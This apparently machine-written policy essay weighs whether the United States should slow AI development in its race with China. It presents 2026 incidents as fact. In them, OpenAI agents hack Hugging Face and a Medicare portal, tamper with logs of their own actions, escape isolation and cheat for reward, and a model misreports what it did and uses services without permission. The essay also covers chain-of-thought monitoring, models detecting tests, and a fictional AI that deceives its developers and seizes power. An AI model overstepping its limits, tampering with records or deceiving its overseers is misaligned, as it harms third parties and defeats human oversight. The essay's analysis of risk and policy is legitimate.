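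Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and reading this "chain of thought" is one of the main ways developers discover what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor, because its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to the news site Transformer.

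OpenAI's monitor relied largely on the chain of thought to flag misbehaviour in the coding tasks, so flags might have dropped partly because the monitor could detect less of it. The computer-use result is less exposed to this problem because it counts outcomes such as an unauthorised payment, which is visible whatever the model wrote beforehand.

Recognising tests could also make a model look worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's internet was a simulation, and sometimes noticed inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the internet was simulated, the 29.2 per cent figure would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour on the real internet. But OpenAI's system card notes that other companies' models had previously attacked real targets after wrongly deciding that the targets were simulated.

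### The decision to release Astra

Before the release, OpenAI let two outside groups test Astra for misalignment. AISI found the out-of-scope attacks but could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had influenced them. In another test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted. It cautioned that its tests covered a narrow range of behaviour and might miss other problems.

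Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In 41 per cent of samples at a high level of reasoning effort, and 51 per cent at the highest, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

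The outside testers had therefore neither shown that Astra was safe nor found it too dangerous to release. OpenAI decided to release it, mainly because its own tests showed that Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol did. At considerable expense, OpenAI also added automatic monitoring wherever outside customers let Astra use tools.

OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI says its rules require such a model to have safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. It also says that in August it had paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

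OpenAI knowingly released Astra, a model that sometimes exceeded its instructions. Its stated reason was a comparison with its own older model, Sol. This differs from the middle form of the argument, because OpenAI did not claim that a rival would overtake it. The comparison makes sense for a customer who would otherwise use Sol, but it is less convincing for society because Astra can do more damage when it misbehaves. If serious misbehaviour becomes half as common but each case does three times as much harm, total harm rises by half.

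The company did not always choose to release. By the end of September it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

### The case for tolerating faults

Businesses use cars that sometimes crash and employ people who sometimes exceed their authority, because the benefits are greater than the losses. Suppose an AI agent saves a firm $20 on each task and makes a serious mistake once in 1,600 tasks, the rate at which OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra. If the average mistake costs $10,000, the firm loses $6.25 a task and the agent is well worth using, but at $100,000 a mistake it loses $62.50 a task and should stop using the agent. Whether a fault is tolerable therefore depends on the size of the loss as well as the rate, and nobody knows what figure to use for the loss from a system that could cause a catastrophe.

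Another argument is that developers learn what to fix from early failures, while the damage is still small. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began training its models to report an impossible task instead of looking for a way round it, and to distrust instructions from agents they don't know. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate how training led to the worst ones. AISI based its September simulation on real incidents and found this a useful way to look for similar failures.

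This is a strong argument for studying faulty systems, but a weaker one for using them at full speed. OpenAI learned from the attack partly because it stopped some of its work to investigate. AISI also cautioned that past incidents reveal little about kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

The best argument for tolerance is that an operator can limit the damage even when the model is unreliable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

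Those figures may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitors after seeing what they needed to catch. They still suggest that a developer can use an imperfectly aligned model with far less risk than the July attack implies. However, OpenAI already had most of these safeguards in July but had not applied them to that test. Applying them everywhere has since taken a lot of engineering work and delayed its research. A government that defends the middle form by pointing to safeguards has to accept such delays, even though it tolerated the misbehaviour to avoid delay.

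### When the fault is disregard for limits

An AI's disregard for limits is worse than most faults because it can stop people from correcting its other faults. People correct an AI by seeing what it did, blocking it from doing more and training it to behave differently.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' misbehaviour interfered with each of these. They researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. They got past the barriers meant to isolate them. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and OpenAI found that the run had reinforced this behaviour. If a developer rewards a model for results and doesn't notice how it got them, more training can produce more cheating.

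Defenders of the middle form can correctly reply that these agents interfered with correction only to pass a test, not to preserve themselves, and that OpenAI could isolate the model responsible as soon as it understood what had happened. But an agent can make correction difficult without caring about its own survival if it has a goal that correction would prevent it from reaching.

The operator's defences also have to keep up with the model's abilities. In December AISI published results from a test on a well-defended simulated company network. Sol did not take over the network in any run, while Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical success took Astra 43 hours and $429 of computing, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours and $168.

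AISI had given the models that task, so the result isn't evidence of disobedience. It had also turned off their safeguards, and no security team was there to respond. But the result shows how quickly a barrier that stops one model can fail to stop the next. The middle form is therefore easier to defend for Sol than for Astra, and it will become harder to defend with each new model unless obedience improves at least as fast as ability.

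### A liability to its owner

A system that exceeds its orders can also harm the country or company that built it. Hugging Face reported the July break-in to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had not acted maliciously. However, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said the incident was likely to raise questions about who is liable. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files.

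Australia is an American ally and OpenAI is a private company, so an apology may be enough. It would be more dangerous if an American military system broke into a Chinese government network during a crisis over Taiwan. Suppose a commander orders an agent to disable one radar station. The agent finds the station well protected, so it attacks a satellite network that the station uses and that also warns China of nuclear attack. Chinese officers would have no reason to think this was a malfunction. The United States might then be at risk of nuclear war because of an attack that nobody ordered.

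Armies value subordinates who can improvise, and some officers would say they want the same initiative from an AI system, since one that finds an unexpected way in could win a battle. But a good subordinate improvises to achieve what the commander wants, and understands why some targets are off limits. The agents in July misunderstood how the test would score them and spent days attacking a company, so their disobedience neither made them more effective nor benefited them.

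The liability for an AI's misbehaviour may be small enough to accept or insure in ordinary commercial use. It is hardest to accept where advocates of racing most want an advantage, because an AI that can defeat a rival's defences can also start a conflict with that rival.

### Do China's developers face the same problem?

Most of the evidence about Chinese models is indirect. AISI found that two recent open models from Chinese laboratories, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, could hack about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stays that short, Chinese laboratories will soon have models as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach that level soon.

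The causes of the July attack were not specific to the United States. OpenAI attributed it to cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents' readiness to adopt each other's goals. Chinese laboratories also train models by rewarding them for completing difficult tasks, so they should expect similar faults. Those that train on the outputs of American models may copy some of those models' faults along with their abilities. Xi's power to give orders to Chinese laboratories doesn't help their engineers make models obey.

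Chinese developers might still be less exposed to misbehaviour if they give their agents shorter tasks or monitor them more closely, or more exposed if they spend less on safety. Outsiders know about the American incidents largely because the companies and government testers published them, so a lack of similar reports from China would not show that its models behave better.

A country that tolerates misbehaviour to stay ahead may have a rival with the same problem. In that case, China could take time to fix its systems, and it would not pull ahead while the United States fixed its own. Or it could keep using systems that are a liability to it. The danger would remain either way, since a Chinese system that escaped control could harm Americans too. But the strong form of the argument compares an uncontrolled American AI with a controlled Chinese one, and its supporters would have to explain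 how China had solved a problem that American companies had not.

### A committee vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues, is fiction written as a forecast. It describes a race between OpenBrain, an invented American company, and a Chinese project about two months behind it. OpenBrain's researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence that their newest system, which does most of the company's AI research, is deceiving them. A committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using the system, and the story has a different ending for each decision.

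In one ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. Engineers make quick changes, and the warning signs disappear. But the system is still misaligned, and it designs a successor that is loyal to itself. People trust the successor with more and more power, and eventually it kills them. In the other ending, the committee restricts the system and investigates. Researchers catch it lying, shut it down and rebuild from older models whose reasoning they can read. The United States keeps its lead, but a very small group ends up with enormous power. China's AI turns out to be misaligned in both endings.

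The vote is a clear example of the middle form. A calculation with invented figures shows how strong the evidence must be to justify stopping. Suppose an American AI that people control scores 1, a controlled Chinese AI scores 0.4 and loss of control scores 0. Suppose also that stopping would certainly fix the fault but give China an even chance of getting ahead for good. Stopping then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If *p* is the chance that the system is dangerously misaligned, carrying on scores 1 − *p*. The committee should therefore stop if *p* is above 30 per cent, which is well short of proof.

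If China's AI has the same chance *p* of being dangerous, and China doesn't stop to check, a Chinese victory is worth less. Stopping then scores only 0.5 + 0.2(1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to 37.5 per cent. A shared problem can therefore be a reason to continue, as in Tan's saviour premium, but on these figures it doesn't come close to justifying a demand for certainty that the AI is dangerous before stopping.

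The story is fiction, so its endings are not evidence of what would happen. The system is misaligned whichever way the committee votes, so the story can't show how often signs like these would be false alarms. It also assumes that the American lead would survive the slowdown.

The committee's difficulty is realistic, however. When warning signs disappear after a repair, people cannot easily tell whether the system has improved or the fault has only become harder to see. OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem with Astra, which broke fewer rules than Sol but also revealed less in its reasoning. Transformer notes that models began to rely less on written reasoning months earlier than they do in *AI 2027*.

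A committee could also restrict the system without stopping its use completely. It could take the system off the design of its successor and keep it on work that people can check while the committee looks for better evidence. If that halved the company's speed for four weeks, the company would lose two weeks of a two-month lead.

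## What would slowing down cost, and would the rival slow too?

The committee in *AI 2027* had a two-month lead that it could give up by slowing down. The real American lead is probably longer, although estimates of it measure different things. A month's delay also would not necessarily bring China a month closer, because part of Chinese companies' progress comes from American models.

### How long is the lead?

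Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the release dates of American and Chinese models with similar abilities. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. AISI's range of four to seven months covers only the hacking ability of two Chinese models that anyone can download.

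Release dates probably understate the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the lead to allow for this.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, instead estimates the gap from computing power. It estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese companies recover half of that, 6.5 months, through distillation. ChinaTalk adds a similar amount to the gap Epoch observed and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely.

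| Estimate | What it measures | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking ability of two open Chinese models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, by date of public release | About 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | The same, allowing for unreleased American models | About 9 months |
| IFP | What computing power alone would produce | About 13 months |
| ChinaTalk | General ability if China could not follow American work | 13–14 months |

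The last two rows are not independent, because ChinaTalk uses IFP's figure for distillation, and IFP had little evidence for it beyond DeepSeek's experiments. The first two rows are based on models that people have tested.

The relevant figure depends on the danger. AISI's estimate is the most useful for a bank that fears hackers, because the bank needs to know what hackers can download today. A government that fears a decisive strategic advantage should care more about the best unreleased models, where the American lead is longer.

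### How Chinese companies keep up

An AI company that is a few months behind the leader can keep pace with less effort. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to meet less wind. The follower can use distillation, or it can copy methods that the leader has already shown to work, steal them, or read about them in a blog post. It can also buy the same training material later for less. If one of two otherwise identical laboratories waits until the price has fallen by 90%, it gets the same result and can spend the savings on something else.

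Much of the copying concerns programming. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained about in February, about 13 million came from the Chinese company MiniMax, which focused on coding by AI agents. In September, a campaign of 151 million exchanges, which ChinaTalk attributes to Alibaba, targeted software engineering and long tasks. These abilities worry Amodei most because an AI that programs well can help build its successor.

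American companies have started hiding their models' full reasoning to defend against distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But when a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see everything it does. A Chinese laboratory using the model this way can train on those actions without reading the reasoning, and check the code by running it.

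If stronger defences ended drafting completely, China would fall back towards 13 or 14 months behind, and the United States would have a larger lead to use up in a slowdown. But Chinese laboratories would then be progressing on their own, so an American pause would no longer slow them.

### Slowing development itself

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits what companies can use to develop AI, such as computing power or AI systems that do research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a substantial part of the American lead but probably not all of it, mainly because each step up in ability takes several times more computing than the last. A company that loses half its computing therefore loses much less than half its progress.

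IFP's figures give a rough estimate of the effect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 3.25 months.

| Share of their computing that American companies use | Advantage over China | Lead from computing alone | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
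| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A sixteenth | None | 0 | 0 |

Halving their computing would therefore shorten American companies' actual lead by about a month and a half. The table shows the eventual gap, assuming that China's computing stays the same and drafting always recovers half the gap. If drafting recovered a fixed 6.5 months instead, American companies that used a quarter of their computing would have no lead left. That seems too pessimistic, since a slower leader gives its followers less to copy.

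A ban on using AI for research could set American companies back further. If help from AI accounted for all of the doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic, American companies would work at half their present speed without it. After a year, they would have lost six months of a seven-month lead, unless Chinese laboratories slowed down too. Those laboratories might slow down because they would have less American work to build on, but nobody has measured by how much.

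### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Suppose they delay every release by six months. Before the delay, Chinese models are about nine months behind the best unreleased American model and seven months behind the best public one. The effect of the delay depends on how much Chinese laboratories rely on released American models.

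| Reliance on released models | Gap to the best unreleased model | Gap to the best public model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 9 months | 7 months |
| Complete | 15 months | 7 months |
| Half | 12 months | 4 months |
| None | 9 months | 1 month |

In this illustration, the gap to the best American model never shrinks, and it grows if the Chinese rely on drafting at all. ChinaTalk therefore argues that release delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might even extend it. But the publicly visible gap might shrink from seven months to one. Sacks treated a single Chinese model at the top of a leaderboard as a reason to avoid regulation, so a delay could still look like a defeat even if it didn't reduce American capability.

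Companies would also lose some income. ChinaTalk doubts that it would all go to their Chinese competitors, which are still small. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

This scenario does little to prevent loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests, and holding back a release would not have stopped them. A company could even use the unreleased model to build the next one while it waited. ChinaTalk accepts that release delays are not pacing, because they don't slow the growth of capabilities. Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a model to improve later ones would partly address the problem, but it would also slow development.

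### The cost of ordinary safety rules

Most proposed laws would require much less than either scenario. Bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. Alexander estimated the cost of such bills in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* in November 2025.

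He estimated the annual budgets of two nonprofits that already run such tests at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, and allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work. GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested a total increase of 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for rules that might come later, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

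If training costs rose by 2 per cent, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large. If a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, as Alexander assumes, the company would lose three to six days of that lead.

Alexander considers the objection that each rule might really add 10 per cent to the cost of training, and that legislators might pass ten of them. Together, the ten rules would make training 2.6 times as expensive and use up between five and ten months of the lead. The worry is therefore reasonable for someone who expects each safety law to lead to a stricter one, though it applies more to the tenth law than to the first.

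Alexander's main reply is that chips matter far more. He cites an IFP projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If those ratios held for all computing, the difference between them would amount to roughly six months to a year, more than 50 times the time lost to the safety rules. Selling advanced chips to China openly could cut the ratio to about two. Alexander finds it strange that Sacks opposed safety rules for the sake of the race while working to loosen chip controls.

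Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. But the estimate is mostly about money, while the proposals of late 2026 would cause delays. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days adds little to the price of a training run, but Lifland's group estimates that it would delay the automation of AI research by about two months.

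### Stolen models and faster research

If Chinese spies stole an American company's best model, most of the lead would vanish at once. This would be worst during a pause, because the company would have slowed down relying on a lead it no longer had. But racing is a poor defence against theft, because a faster company has a better model to steal. China would still need chips to run the stolen model for many users, so controls on computing would matter even after a theft.

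A more difficult objection is that the effect of a short delay could grow once AI does most AI research. Suppose, using invented figures, that each country gains 1 unit of capability a month until it reaches the capability level needed to automate research, and 10 units a month afterwards. If the United States automates research in month 24 and China in month 30, the United States is 60 units ahead in month 30. If the United States had paused for a month early on, it would have automated research in month 25 and been only 50 units ahead in month 30. The pause would have put it 1 unit behind where it would otherwise have been at first, and 10 units behind by month 30.

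Whether those 10 units matter depends on premise 2, that being first matters greatly. The United States still automates research five months before China. If it took a gap of 55 units to dominate the other side, the month's pause would have removed the United States' chance to do so. If 40 were enough, or if no gap of this kind gave anyone control over a nuclear power, the pause would have changed little. Someone who wants time for safety research has the most reason to want it just before month 24.

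The objection is therefore strong if a delay would use up most of the lead, but fairly weak if it would last only a few weeks. Sacks's claim that "every month counts" would be right if the two countries were nearly level and close to automating research, but most estimates still put them at least six months apart.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses offer some evidence about what a developer loses by stopping. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported on 19 August that the company had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in Astra. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* describes a narrower pause, which covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to release and gave the company time to improve security, isolation and monitoring. OpenAI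 began to release Astra in early September.

In late September OpenAI paused again, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. It set no end date. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất do lo ngại*, the company would resume training its most advanced models only once it was confident that it had more safeguards.

A few days later OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessors in tests of whether it did what the user intended, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. It did not always report honestly what it had done, and it sometimes carried on with a task and used outside services without permission. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists honesty among the failures.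 The model was better than earlier ones at complex tasks, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers would probably have bought.

The cancellation set OpenAI back less than it might seem, because the company planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. By December, AISI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The September pause may still have been in effect then, since OpenAI said that it had not affected GPT-6.1 Astra.

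Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays automated research by only a few days, even though six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. A pause can therefore attract a lot of attention without shortening the lead much, and for the same reason it may add little time for safety.

### Did China gain from them?

Chinese companies still trailed the leading American ones in the months after the pauses. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In September, Mozilla had put the gap at three to six months for models that anyone can download. The article suggests it could widen to nine. Artificial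 Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese scores, so the ranking is better evidence than the number of points.

The ranking also suggests that if one American company paused, its American rivals would be the first to gain. OpenAI's customers could turn to Anthropic, Google or Meta before they needed a Chinese model. Each company has good reason to fear pausing alone, but its competitors are mostly American, and an American law could make all the American companies pause together.

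The pauses don't prove that slowing down is safe, because they were short and Chinese laboratories soon had a larger problem. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. Suppliers of advanced chips to a foreign data centre now need a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

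ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's AI computing and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. Every tenth of this rented computing that the rule actually stops would delay China in reaching a given level of frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by nearly six months. China's AI capabilities would probably be delayed less, because distillation and theft could make up part of the difference.

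Chinese companies felt the effects within weeks. Martin Lau, president of Tencent, said training of its Hunyuan models would slow, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said the chip rules and the crackdown on distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. But The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that firms that build AI into their own products had hardly noticed.

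The squeeze may not last. The rule exempts chips used only to recommend content, such as videos, and a loose reading of that exemption could let a lot of computing through. Mint adds that middlemen might rent chips in Japan or Kazakhstan. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all, since Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down amid a scandal over chips reaching China. Amodei's plan depends on the enforcement of controls like these to create the time he wants to spend.

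### Would China choose to slow down?

A shortage of chips slows Chinese laboratories whether or not they want to be careful. That does not show whether Beijing would choose to slow down, but its behaviour so far does not fit a flat-out race. It has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington allows, so that companies buy Chinese ones instead. A government that believed the next few months would decide who ruled the world would probably take every chip it could get.

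Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". He says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, accepts weaker models until then, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the Americans do. If he is right, the United States could slow its frontier AI development without losing much ground in the contest China is trying to win. Rules that burden schools and hospitals for using AI could set it back more. But a fast follower also has little reason to stop before the leader does, since it stays behind as long as the leader keeps moving.

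Chinese officials have said little in favour of slowing down. The Chinese experts Global Times quoted in September saw Amodei's appeal as another attempt to contain China, which is understandable because his plan combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls. On 19 November, however, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A government can agree with that broad principle without slowing AI development.

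ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* expects a Chinese laboratory to match Anthropic's Mythos before long, and asks whether Xi would license such a model, lock it down or let the company release it. Mythos alarmed the White House enough that it began, in effect, to approve advanced models before release. If Beijing held back its own first model of that kind, that would be better evidence of restraint than a speech, because Beijing would be giving up an advantage.

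### What the two governments have agreed

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Before his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

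The summit still produced an agreement to hold regular talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They published nearly identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and neither limits what anyone may build.

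On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how people keep control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

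Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", a clear change from September. But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent was saying in the same days that the United States "must stay ahead", because its own laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two views are compatible, but a Chinese official who hears both, three days after new limits on chips, has some reason to doubt that Washington wants mutual restraint. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) lists those limits among the strains on the two countries' improved relations.

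The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept an agreement that would keep it in second place.

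### Reporting incidents

The incident channel requires less trust than a limit on development, but neither country clearly has everything it requires. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo suggests an AI agent's unauthorised entry into a website or network in either country could qualify.

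Reporting many incidents is still voluntary for American companies, so Washington may never hear about some of them and cannot promise to tell Beijing about them all. Companies can also be slow to discover incidents, as OpenAI was in July. If its agents had attacked a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, a warning from Washington might have come too late to prevent a crisis, though it could still have helped Beijing understand that nobody had ordered the attack.

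Even a good channel would not change the race, but it would make an accident less likely to start a conflict. The earlier example of an American agent that attacks a Chinese satellite network carries that risk.

### What a limit would have to verify

Countries that agreed to slow down would need to know where each other's advanced chips are and what their owners do with them. Large training runs are the natural thing to limit, because they use tens of thousands of chips for months. If a run needs 300,000 chip-months, a cluster of 100,000 chips can finish it in three months, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need two and a half years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small clusters for a while. But if better methods halved the required chip-months every year, the same small cluster could finish a run started one year later in 15 months, and one started two years later in under eight.

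Outsiders can already find some of the largest sites. Epoch tracks data centres outside China with likely Chinese tenants, and three complexes in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the computing power it has found in them. Proving that no other sites exist is harder. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that China can use the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100 chips for advanced training. A secret cluster of 100,000 would be less than 3 per cent of that total, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 97 per cent of the chips.

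The record on smuggling is discouraging. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Washington had legal power over Nvidia all along. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. That would help inspectors locate Nvidia's chips, but not Huawei's or Alibaba's. The new export rules push Chinese companies towards those domestic chips, which lengthens the American lead but makes a later agreement harder to check.

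Even a complete list of chips would not show whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. The problem has grown because companies now do more of their training after a model's initial training on text. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that this later stage took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, while the initial stage's share would fall from 67 to 7 per cent. In much of the later stage, the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, which uses chips much as serving customers does. A treaty that limited only the initial stage would therefore leave most training unrestricted.

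Inspectors would need access to the data centre or to records from the chips to tell the two uses apart, and companies would fear that this would expose their secrets. American companies have already withheld some access from evaluators they chose themselves, so they would be unlikely to grant it to Chinese inspectors. Better methods are even harder to inspect, because a researcher can memorise an idea and take it out of the building. Inspectors checking a limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei would most like to slow, would need to know how much of a company's research its AI systems were doing. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only estimate how much AI had helped.
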